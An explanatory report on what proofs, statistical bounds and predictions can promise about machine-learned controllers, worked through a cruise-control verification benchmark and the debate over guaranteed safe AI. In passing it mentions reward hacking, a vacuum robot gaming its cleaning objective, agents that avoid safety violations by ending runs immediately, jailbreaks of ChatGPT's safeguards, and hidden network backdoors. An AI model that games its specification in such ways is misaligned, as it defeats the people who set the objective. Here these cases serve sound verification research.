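# What can and cannot be promised about a machine-learned controller: behavioural guarantees and performance predictions

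## The two kinds of promise and what each must state

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next. It takes in measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and outputs an action, such as an acceleration. For most of the history of control engineering, people designed the rule for choosing the action by hand. In a machine-learned controller, a training procedure produces the rule from examples or by trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The machine-learning literature calls such a controller a policy.

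A behavioural guarantee for a machine-learned controller is a proof that a stated requirement holds in every case that a stated model allows. A performance prediction is an estimate of how often, or how well, the controller will succeed under stated conditions. A statistical guarantee falls between the two. It is a bound on the success rate, computed from a sample of test runs, that has a known, small chance of being wrong. Authors use "guarantee" for all of these and for weaker claims, so readers can't tell from the word alone what is being promised.

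### The controller in its loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when it gets too close to the car ahead. Researchers have used it as a test case for years. This report uses the version in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers a yearly friendly competition between programs that try to prove properties of neural network controllers. In this version, two cars travel in one lane, and the rear car, which engineers call the ego car, has the controller.

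Engineers call the thing under control the plant. Here the plant is the pair of cars together with their equations of motion. Each car has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, and they change as follows:

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

The dot means rate of change, $a_c$ is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and the last term is air drag. In the third equation, the real acceleration lags behind the commanded one but covers most of the difference within a second.

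The network has five layers of 20 neurons each and fewer than 2,000 weights in total. Its inputs are the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed of the two cars. Its output is the ego car's commanded acceleration. It issues a new command every 0.1 seconds and holds it until the next one.

The controller and the plant form a closed loop. Each command changes the speed and distance, which become the network's next inputs. This happens 50 times in five seconds. A slightly wrong command early on alters every later input, so knowing how the network responds to any single input is not enough to determine what the car will do.

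Engineers mostly train such networks in one of two ways. Imitation learning adjusts the weights until the network's actions match recorded ones. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) used recordings of people driving. The recorded actions can also come from another controller. For a small wheeled vehicle in the 2026 competition, they came from a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by using a model of the plant to predict its future behaviour.

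In reinforcement learning there are no recorded actions to copy. The network acts, usually in a simulator, a numerical reward follows each step, and the procedure shifts the weights so as to raise the expected total. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, write that total as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr]$$

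where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the cruise controller in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), each successful control action earned 25 points.

Both procedures improve either the average match with the examples or the average reward. A controller can score very well on either average and still run too close to the car ahead once in a thousand trips. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point to reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in ways nobody intended, and to overfitting, where it copies its examples too closely to handle anything else. A promise about behaviour therefore requires a statement of the required behaviour and a check, both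 separate from training.

### Writing the requirement down

A specification states precisely what behaviour is required or forbidden. In the benchmark, the distance between the cars must not fall below a safe distance, which is 10 metres plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the safe distance is 52 metres.

Temporal logic is the usual notation for such statements. It takes simple yes-or-no facts about the system at one moment and adds operators for time: "always", "eventually", "until" and "at the next step". Signal temporal logic, the variant for physical quantities that vary continuously, also attaches a time interval to these operators. The cruise control requirement then fits on one line:

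$$\Box_{[0,5]}\;\bigl(x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \,\ge\, 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}\bigr)$$

The square means "always", so the formula is true if, throughout the first five seconds, the gap between the cars is at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed. *OVERT* (2021), which describes an earlier proof program, has nearly the same formula for its own cruise controller, with time counted in steps from 1 to 55.

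Signal temporal logic also gives each run a number, called its robustness, that measures how far the run satisfies or violates the formula. For an "always" formula like this one, the robustness is the smallest margin during the run. A run whose smallest margin is 3 metres scores 3, and one that falls 2 metres short of the limit at its worst point scores −2.

A formula can be stricter or looser than its plain-language description. Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as checking whether there is a collision, but a car whose gap drops to 51 metres at 30 metres per second violates the formula and is not close to crashing. An ego car that brakes to a standstill on an open motorway satisfies the formula. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a test procedure for controllers whose workings the vendor keeps secret, addresses a similar case, in which an agent avoids every safety violation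 by ending each run immediately. The procedure counts a run as a failure if the agent breaks a safety limit or does not achieve the task.

### The benchmark as a guarantee

With the specification fixed (call it $\varphi$), a behavioural guarantee has this form:

$$\text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } w \in W:\quad \xi(x_0, w) \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

Here $X_0$ is a set of starting states, $W$ is a set of disturbances (gusts, sensor errors, the actions of other drivers), and $\xi(x_0,w)$ is the trajectory that the closed loop follows from $x_0$ under $w$. The guarantee must hold for every starting state in $X_0$ and every disturbance in $W$, so a single violating run refutes it. Even a small interval of starting speeds contains infinitely many values, and the proof has to cover all of them.

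For the cruise controller, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the ego car between 10 and 11, so the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The lead car's speed is between 32 and 32.2 metres per second, the ego car's is between 30 and 30.2, and neither is accelerating. Then the lead car's commanded acceleration drops to −2 metres per second squared. The guarantee is that, from every such start, the ego car keeps the safe distance for the next five seconds. All four programs in the 2026 competition proved this, though one did so for a variant in which the network acts continuously.

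The proof covers only one braking command, so $W$ has a single member. It does not cover a lead car that brakes at −3 or starts at 31 metres per second, or anything that happens after five seconds. In the worst start, the gap is 79 metres, the lead car is travelling at 32 metres per second and the ego car at 30.2. If the ego car had no working controller and held its speed, the benchmark's equations give a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds, against a required 52.3, so a car that never reacts satisfies the specification. If the lead car kept braking, the same car would violate it before seven seconds had passed. Even an ego car that gently sped up, under a constant command of 0.5 metres per second squared, would pass over the five seconds, ending with a gap of about 62 metres against a required 55. From that start the proof rules out little besides hard, sustained acceleration, so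 it is weak evidence that the network brakes well.

It also matters which model of the plant a proof uses. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, tested a harsher version of the same scenario, with a commanded −5 and a starting gap of only 59 to 62 metres. On a linear model without drag, they proved that the car kept a safe distance when the lead car started at 27 to 30 metres per second; below 27 the system was unsafe. When they added drag, every case they tried was unsafe, although at 30 metres per second drag slows a car by less than 0.05 metres per second squared. They attributed the result to the network having learned on the linear model. Drag was not the only change, however, because one model used discrete time and the other continuous time. The first proof contained no error, but it did not carry over to a plant that most people would have called the same.

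Experiments are needed to determine whether a proof carries over to a physical machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) ran a small test with an autonomous racing car controlled by a neural network. They found that successful proofs were strongly correlated with safe driving in cases that resembled the modelled environment.

### The benchmark as a prediction

A performance prediction replaces "for every" with "on average". It needs an environment distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different situations occur. Write $D$ for the distribution and $E$ for one situation drawn from it. The predicted quantity is

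$$p = \Pr_{E \sim D}\bigl[\text{the run in } E \text{ satisfies } \varphi\bigr]$$

A failure probability is strictly an average. If a failed run counts as 1 and a successful run as 0, it is the expected value, as Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*.

The cruise control benchmark has ranges but no probabilities, so whoever wants a prediction must supply them. Suppose an engineer takes starting gaps, speeds and braking strengths from traffic records, including the rare driver who stamps on the pedal. The promise might then read: in 99.7 per cent of braking encounters drawn from this distribution, the ego car keeps the safe distance for five seconds. (The figure is invented for illustration.)

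The advantage of this prediction is that it covers situations the proof left out, including hard braking. But it does not show which encounters make up the other 0.3 per cent. They may be scattered at random, or they may be all the encounters with braking harder than −6, in which case the controller will fail every time a driver meets such braking. The prediction also does not show whether next year's traffic will resemble the records.

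If the proof of a behavioural guarantee holds, the success probability on the same model is 1 for any distribution confined to the proved ranges. The reverse does not follow, because even a success rate of 100 per cent leaves room for starting states from which the controller fails but which the distribution makes very unlikely.

Averages over environments can also hide the differences between them. Schnitzer and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent must take five steps along a row of cells and slips off with probability $q$ at each step, so it succeeds with probability $(1-q)^5$. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time if the slip probability is 1 per cent, but only 33 per cent of the time if it is 20 per cent. If half of all environments are of each sort, the average is 64 per cent, which is far from the success rate in either. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore pick a required level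 of performance and ask in what share of environments the policy reaches it. For a required success rate of 90 per cent, that share is one half, which is more useful to a buyer than the average.

### The statistical guarantee in between

Nobody knows $p$ for a real controller. What an engineer can do is run trials, each trial being one run from start to finish, and compute from the results a value $\underline{p}$ that is very probably no higher than the true success rate:

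$$\Pr\bigl[\,p \ge \underline{p}\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

For the cruise controller, the promise might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the car keeps the safe distance in at least 99 per cent of encounters. The 99 per cent describes the car's behaviour, and the 95 per cent describes the evidence for it. If many engineers repeated the whole series of trials, at most one in twenty would arrive at a bound that was too optimistic. GS and colleagues make the same distinction, with a confidence level for the uncertainty of a finite sample and a reliability threshold for the failure rate the operator will accept. Running more trials can raise the confidence, but it does not make the car safer. Such promises are called "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the remaining risk.

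Vincent and colleagues treat a complete run as a single draw from an elaborate random number generator, so the bound depends on the number of runs and the chosen error rate, not on the robot's complexity. The method requires independent and identically distributed trials, meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. It does not require equations for the plant or access to the network's internals.

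Keeping trials independent takes some care. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and fresh sensor and actuator noise for every trial, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over from the previous run. Independence is harder to achieve on a test track. Two hundred braking trials on one wet afternoon share the same rain, tyres and stretch of tarmac. They are good evidence about braking that afternoon, but may be little better than a single trial as evidence about braking in general. The 50 commands within a run also do not count as 50 trials, since each depends on the ones before.

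Vincent and colleagues add a second assumption, that the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness the robot will meet in use. They say that neither assumption ever holds exactly in practice. Trials on the physical robot can replace simulation, but their value depends on how closely the test site resembles the place of use.

### What has to be on the label

To be complete, any promise about a controller must state the property, the operating conditions, the length of operation, the model or sampling assumption, and the confidence. The entries for the cruise controller are as follows.

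| | Behavioural guarantee | Performance prediction | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Safe distance at every moment | Share of runs that keep the safe distance | Lower bound on that share |
| Operating conditions | Stated ranges of position and speed; lead car commanded to −2 | A distribution of braking encounters | The distribution behind the trials |
| Length of operation | 5 seconds | 5 seconds per encounter | 5 seconds per encounter |
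| Assumption | The plant equations; a new command every 0.1 seconds | Future traffic follows the distribution | Independent trials; test conditions match use |
| Confidence | Certain, if the model is right | None, until someone tests the prediction | 95 per cent |

Operating conditions can be a set of tested combinations rather than a fixed range for each variable. GS and colleagues run a controller under a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels and certify it only for the part of the grid where it passes, which they call the operational design domain.

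When a promise is stated as a rate, it is easy to overlook the length of operation. If a controller passes 99.9 per cent of five-second encounters, a car that meets a thousand independent encounters of this kind in a year has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once that year.

A small detail of the model can change the result of verification. On a pendulum benchmark in the 2026 competition, three programs proved the requirement for a network that acts every 0.05 seconds, while the fourth assumed that the network acts continuously and found a violation.

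Some published guarantees are actually performance predictions. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), on robots that learn from demonstrations, introduces an "execution guarantee" that a policy started within a certain region will achieve the highest task success rate it is capable of. If that rate is 70 per cent, a robot that fails three times in ten still meets the guarantee. This is a prediction because it claims that the policy will match its past performance. The guarantee is useful for deciding when a robot should start, and it needs no model of the plant.

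### Hand-designed controllers rest on models too

All of this also applies to controllers that don't use machine learning. Engineers were proving properties of controllers long before controllers contained neural networks, and all of those proofs used a model of the plant. Manganaris and colleagues list such methods for controllers based on planning algorithms, optimisation and control theory.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) contains a good example, again about cruise control. It starts from a hand-written rule for which accelerations are permissible at each moment. The proof rests on a condition that holds at the start and that every permissible action preserves:

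$$p_{\text{rel}} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2B\,p_{\text{rel}} \ge v_{\text{rel}}^2$$

Here $p_{\text{rel}}$ is the gap, $v_{\text{rel}}$ the relative speed and $B$ the strongest available braking. Braking at $B$ removes a closing speed $v$ over a distance of $v^2/2B$, so the condition means that an emergency stop still fits into the gap. Each permissible action preserves the condition, so the proof has no time limit, whereas the competition benchmark covers five seconds. The proof assumes that braking at $B$ is always available, and the paper sets $B$ to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, and no road car brakes that hard. The argument still works with a realistic value, but it requires a larger gap, and a still larger one on ice.

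The 2020 paper on energy-efficient control adaptation compares both kinds of controller on the same cruise control task. One is a linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook design that an engineer computes from a linear model and a cost function. The other is a network trained by reinforcement learning. For each, the paper uses a model of the plant to compute a set of states from which the car stays safe. The regulator's set follows directly from a standard optimisation. For the learned controller, the analysis first has to replace the network with a piecewise polynomial approximation and add a bounded disturbance.

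## When a proof is possible, and why it often is not

Proving a behavioural guarantee for a learned controller depends on whether someone can state the property precisely, whether a sound model exists of the plant, the sensors and the people nearby, and whether a computer can finish the check. If any of these conditions fails, the training procedure itself may still supply a bound on how badly the controller can do. The cruise control benchmark meets all three conditions, but each is in doubt for a car that has to avoid pedestrians using a camera.

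### A property precise enough to prove

In signal temporal logic, every basic statement compares a number computed from the state with a threshold, as Manganaris and colleagues explain. "Keep 10 metres apart" is easy to write this way, because the distance can be computed from the two positions and compared with 10. "Recognise a pedestrian" is much harder. The controller's input is a camera image, an array of perhaps a million brightness values, and the specification would need a formula whose value exceeds a threshold for exactly those arrays that show a pedestrian. It would have to include people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a van, and exclude people on posters. Nobody has written such a formula, which is why engineers train networks for the task. Using the trained network as the definition would make the proof empty, because any network would meet a specification defined by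 its own output.

Researchers often prove local robustness instead. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network locally robust at an input if it assigns the same label to every input whose values each differ from the original's by at most $\delta$. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the paper proves robustness at one input for $\delta = 0.025$ and reports a violation at $\delta = 0.05$. Local robustness does not guarantee that the label is correct, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post may still be locally robust at that image. Such a proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and the car will encounter images outside them.

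Another option is to include the pedestrian's position in the state and require the car to keep its distance. The specification is then as simple as the one for cruise control. The difficult part is now the sensor model, which must relate the pedestrian's position to the camera's output.

A precise specification can still be the wrong one. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, it will dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly, and a proof would confirm that it meets its specification. The paper points out that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. People have to find such mistakes by reading the specification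 and watching how a controller behaves under it.

### A model that leaves nothing out

A model is sound if it allows everything the real system can do, though it may also allow more. Engineers can often make the plant model sound by replacing exact values with ranges. The benchmark's equations fix how quickly the car responds to a command, whereas a sound model might allow any response time between half a second and two seconds. A proof on that model covers every car in the range. But wide ranges also allow runs that no real car would produce, and if any of these are unsafe, the proof fails even if the car is safe.

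A proof can also use a range for the error of a simple sensor. If the maker of a radar can state that its reading is always within half a metre of the true distance, the proof can treat the error as a disturbance. How a camera's pixel values relate to the scene depends on light, weather, clothing and dirt on the lens, and nobody has a comparable bound that covers them all.

People are harder still to model, because the only model of a pedestrian that is certain to be sound allows anything a human body can do. Suppose a person stands at the kerb five metres ahead of a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car's stopping distance is $v^2/2B$, so if it is travelling faster than about 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour), it will hit the person if they step out, even if it brakes instantly. So no controller, learned or hand-written, can drive past people that close at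 50 kilometres per hour and provably never hit anyone. A proof becomes possible if we assume that pedestrians don't step out at short range. This assumption is usually true, but the guarantee holds only when it is.

Russell and colleagues see this as the main difference from ordinary software, where engineers define correctness relative to a fixed, known machine. They cite the success of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Robots, however, work in surroundings their designers only partly know. As one way around this, they suggest proving that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For the car, one might prove that it brakes fully whenever its software registers an obstacle within stopping distance. This requires no model of pedestrians or cameras, but the guarantee doesn't cover obstacles the software misses.

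### The cost of the check

Once the property and the model are specified, the remaining obstacle is computation. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each ReLU is either on or off. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard, fast method, can determine whether any input with that pattern violates a linear specification. But a network with 100 ReLUs, the size of the cruise controller, has up to $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

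Katz and colleagues argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them, and nobody has found such an algorithm in more than fifty years.

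Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. It asks whether some choice of true and false makes a list of clauses all true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The proof turns any such list into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and negation becomes $1 - x$. For a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$, a ReLU computes

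$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr)$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the $y$ values. With $n$ clauses, the output can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole list, so a program that could quickly determine which outputs a network can reach could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

This works only if the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, but a network also accepts every value in between. For example, no assignment satisfies all eight possible clauses on three variables. Yet if every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and the output is 8, as if the list were satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added an extra component to the network to force each input close to 0 or 1, but an input of 0.5 passes that test too. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified flaws of this kind and repaired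 the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) restricts the inputs by requiring $x - \max(0, 2x - 1) = 0$. In the range from 0 to 1, only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. The paper uses the construction to turn logical formulas into 96 test problems for verification programs.

The problem stays NP-hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1. The proof encodes all the true/false choices in the base-4 digits of that input, and successive layers extract the digits. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer and remains open with two or three.

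All these results concern whether a violating input exists. A guarantee is the claim that none does, and Bournez and colleagues show that deciding whether this claim is true is coNP-complete, which means it is an NP-complete question with the yes and no answers swapped. Once a violating input is found, running the network on it is enough to demonstrate the violation. But unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt, some networks satisfy their specification even though every proof that they do is enormously long.

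NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and trained networks are not built to encode logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues found that, on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs, their program never had to try both settings for anywhere near all 300 at once. Sälzer and Lange show that the time grows only polynomially if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how large a network a program can handle in practice.

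In a closed loop, the check has to cover every step. Fifty steps of the cruise controller require 50 copies of the network, with 5,000 ReLUs in total. If the plant is also piecewise linear, the check is still a finite number of linear programs. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* using a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation.

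Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that simulates a two-counter machine. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its outputs are their values one instruction later. ReLUs can pick out the right instruction because line numbers are whole numbers. For example, $\max(0,\,1 - \max(0, p-\ell) - \max(0, \ell-p))$ is 1 when the line number $p$ equals $\ell$ and 0 for any other line. The plant returns the network's output as the next state. If the final "stop" line counts as the unsafe state, the closed loop becomes unsafe exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such machines halt. The construction needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. Mathematicians had long known similar results for piecewise-linear systems without neural networks.

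The construction requires counters that can grow without limit. A loop that stores only three 32-bit numbers has $2^{96}$ possible states, so the question is decidable in principle, though no computer could work through them all. Undecidability also rules out only a general method that works for every case, so a particular controller may still have a proof. The hand-written cruise control rule described earlier has a proof of safety that covers unlimited running time, because every permissible action preserves a condition that implies safety.

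Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This does not rule out a proof about a particular program, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof although no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones.

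A feedforward network always finishes after the same number of operations, and a 50-step run is a finite computation, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about a fixed network over a limited time. The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof can require. The theorem matters more for a software agent that writes and runs its own programs, since nobody knows in advance which programs those will be. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. For example, they could let it run only programs that come with a proof, but then it couldn't use many harmless programs for which it had found no proof.

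### Whether training supplies a bound

When the check is out of reach, the training procedure may still provide a bound. For imitation learning it does, though a weak one. Suppose a network copies an expert driver and, in the situations the expert met, chooses a wrong action in one step out of a thousand. Over a trip of 100 steps, one might expect 0.1 wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a much weaker bound:

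$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs at most 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost can be as high as 10.

This happens because the network learned only from situations the expert encountered. Its chance of making a first mistake during the trip is at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway across the lane marking, where the error rate of 0.001 no longer applies. In the worst case, the network gets every remaining step wrong, up to 100 steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. The way one mistake leads to more is called compounding error.

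Errors on the scale the bound allows can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the program trains on correct previous outputs but must use its own when it runs. Their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes at these values, 47 times the naive figure.

They also propose a remedy in which the learner drives, the expert supplies the correct action for every state the learner reaches, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. If the learner's error rate on the states it reaches is $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of three steps, the bound is 0.3. If a mistake is irreversible,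 $u$ can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. The remedy requires an expert to be available throughout training and a half-trained controller to be allowed to drive.

These bounds count an action as wrong whenever it differs from the expert's, which suits a choice between left and right but not a commanded acceleration. A network that outputs −1.98 where the expert chose −2 counts as wrong, so its error rate is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the deviation instead and finds that the worst case is much worse. It constructs problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the plant is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves. Even so, the errors of any smooth, deterministic imitator in use exceed its errors on the expert's data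 by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation that grew by 10 per cent per step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own plant stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner's plant cannot be identified from the recordings. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants, but it would not imitate either expert. Any imitator the learner chooses destabilises one of the two plants. In a simulation of one such hard case, random commands and no commands at all both led to smaller final errors than every learned controller tested.

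The result depends on the learner not knowing the plant's equations, and it concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that a typical robot will fail this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that the error can be reduced by committing to several actions at a time, or by using diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomised process. Copying also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over possible states and the expert keeps the plant stable. If the recordings lack that spread and the plant itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the exponential growth in error.

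Compounding error is a distribution shift that the controller causes. Other shifts have outside causes, and no bound holds under all of them. Suppose a controller fails in one environment out of a thousand. If the next distribution consists entirely of those environments, it will fail every time. If no environment becomes more than $k$ times as likely as before, the failure rate is at most $k$ times the old one, so it can still be bounded if someone can limit the shift. A bound that held under every possible shift would have to hold in each environment separately, which would make it a behavioural guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to environments the controller has not seen, but only if they come from the same distribution as the training environments. A monitor can detect some changes during operation, but it can't extend the old bound to the new conditions.

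### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers conclude that the most capable AI systems need proofs because tests will never be enough. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should assume distribution shift will occur, since using powerful AI creates new situations. Self-driving cars do this to a milder degree, because human drivers become more aggressive around them after getting used to them.

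Their plan has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, they accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. The plan therefore covers more than what this report calls behavioural guarantees.

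Their case against relying on tests is strong. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation, and that someone can hide a backdoor in a network so that detecting it is cryptographically hard. Their historical analogy with bridges is weaker, because it supports modelling but not specifically proof. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade, but engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins.

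In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further, describing a programme, developed with Steve Omohundro, for making harm impossible under the laws of physics. He argues that people could trust a proof from a powerful AI they don't trust, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. A proof checker can be written in about 350 lines of Python. For networks too opaque to verify, he proposes extracting what they have learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. He and Ziming Liu did this with a network that had learned to add binary numbers, and proved the resulting program correct for all numbers.

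Checking a proof does remove the need to trust its author, but people must still judge the specification and the world model, which the checker takes as given. The complexity results also show that for some networks even the shortest proof may be too long to write down. The addition example succeeded on a task with an exact one-line specification and a short known algorithm, but recognising pedestrians has neither.

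Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program-testing library, makes the opposing case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues that its advocates claim too much for it. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification programs can usefully handle. This is a serious objection to direct proofs about a large model's weights, but a weaker one to proofs about a small controller or about code that a large model has written.

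Computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and rounding can invalidate a proof about real numbers if the proof has no margin. But a proof that leaves a metre to spare survives an accumulated rounding error of a millimetre, provided someone has bounded that error. His further objection that rounding makes such proofs irrelevant is therefore overstated. Katz and colleagues listed checking their program's results with exact arithmetic as future work.

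Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. The cruise control proofs support this objection, since they failed when researchers changed the model of the plant. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, since engineers can inspect a written model, test it separately and use it for many controllers. This works for cars and aircraft, where the relevant physics is well understood, but much less well for DNA synthesis. As Hatfield-Dodds describes their proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He replies that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, so nobody can write the model. Even with a perfect model, the proof would require data about the body in question that nobody can measure. A machine could provably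 refuse every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, but the proof would not cover new sequences.

Even if existing systems are too complex to verify, engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible. CSER makes this point about code in general, and Russell and colleagues recommend building AI on verified software and from components whose guarantees combine. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such designs would compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best. He adds that restricting AI to tools is unstable, since a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Verified software and hardware around an AI system would still block many routes to harm, but they wouldn't guarantee how the system behaves through the routes that remain open.

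On present evidence, proof is realistic for narrow properties of small or purpose-built components. Nobody has shown how to write the specification or the world model needed to prove that a controller "causes no harm" in an open environment. The table lists the promises that can still be made when part of what a proof requires is missing.

| Situation | Promise still available |
|---|---|
| Precise property, sound model, affordable check | Behavioural guarantee for the stated conditions and time |
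| Network too large, or no time limit | Behavioural guarantee for a smaller network or a shorter time, or from a condition that every action preserves |
| No sound model, but independent trials are possible | Statistical guarantee for the distribution behind the trials |
| No formula for the property, but people can judge each run | Statistical guarantee on the share of runs that the judges accept |
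| Imitation learning with a known error rate | Bound on average extra cost, useful only for short runs or an expert who can correct mistakes |
| Conditions in service may change without limit | Performance prediction, with no guarantee once conditions change |

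## Proving a property of the network and of the closed loop

Once the property is precise and the model is sound, a computer program called a verifier can search for the proof. Most verifiers first look for an input that violates the property. If they find none, they compute bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into parts and bound each part. For a controller, they must also carry the result through the plant's equations, from one command to the next, until the end of the run.

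A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the first three steps. Its input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \max(0,\,2x-1) + \max(0,\,0.5-x)$$

The claim is that $y$ is at most 1.2. This is true because the output peaks at 1, when $x = 1$. A person can see this from a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs.

### Searching for a violation

Verifiers try falsification, the search for a violation, first because it takes little compute and a single violation disproves the claim. They can try random inputs, but projected gradient descent is usually faster. It computes how the output changes with the input, moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns the input to the permitted range whenever it leaves. From $x = 0.75$, where the slope is 2, the search climbs to $x = 1$ and finds $y = 1$. From $x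 = 0.25$, where the slope is −1, it moves the other way and gets stuck at $x = 0$, where $y$ is only 0.5. If the claim had been that $y$ is at most 0.9, only the first search would have found a violation. Verifiers therefore start from many points, but failing to find a violation from any of them does not prove the claim.

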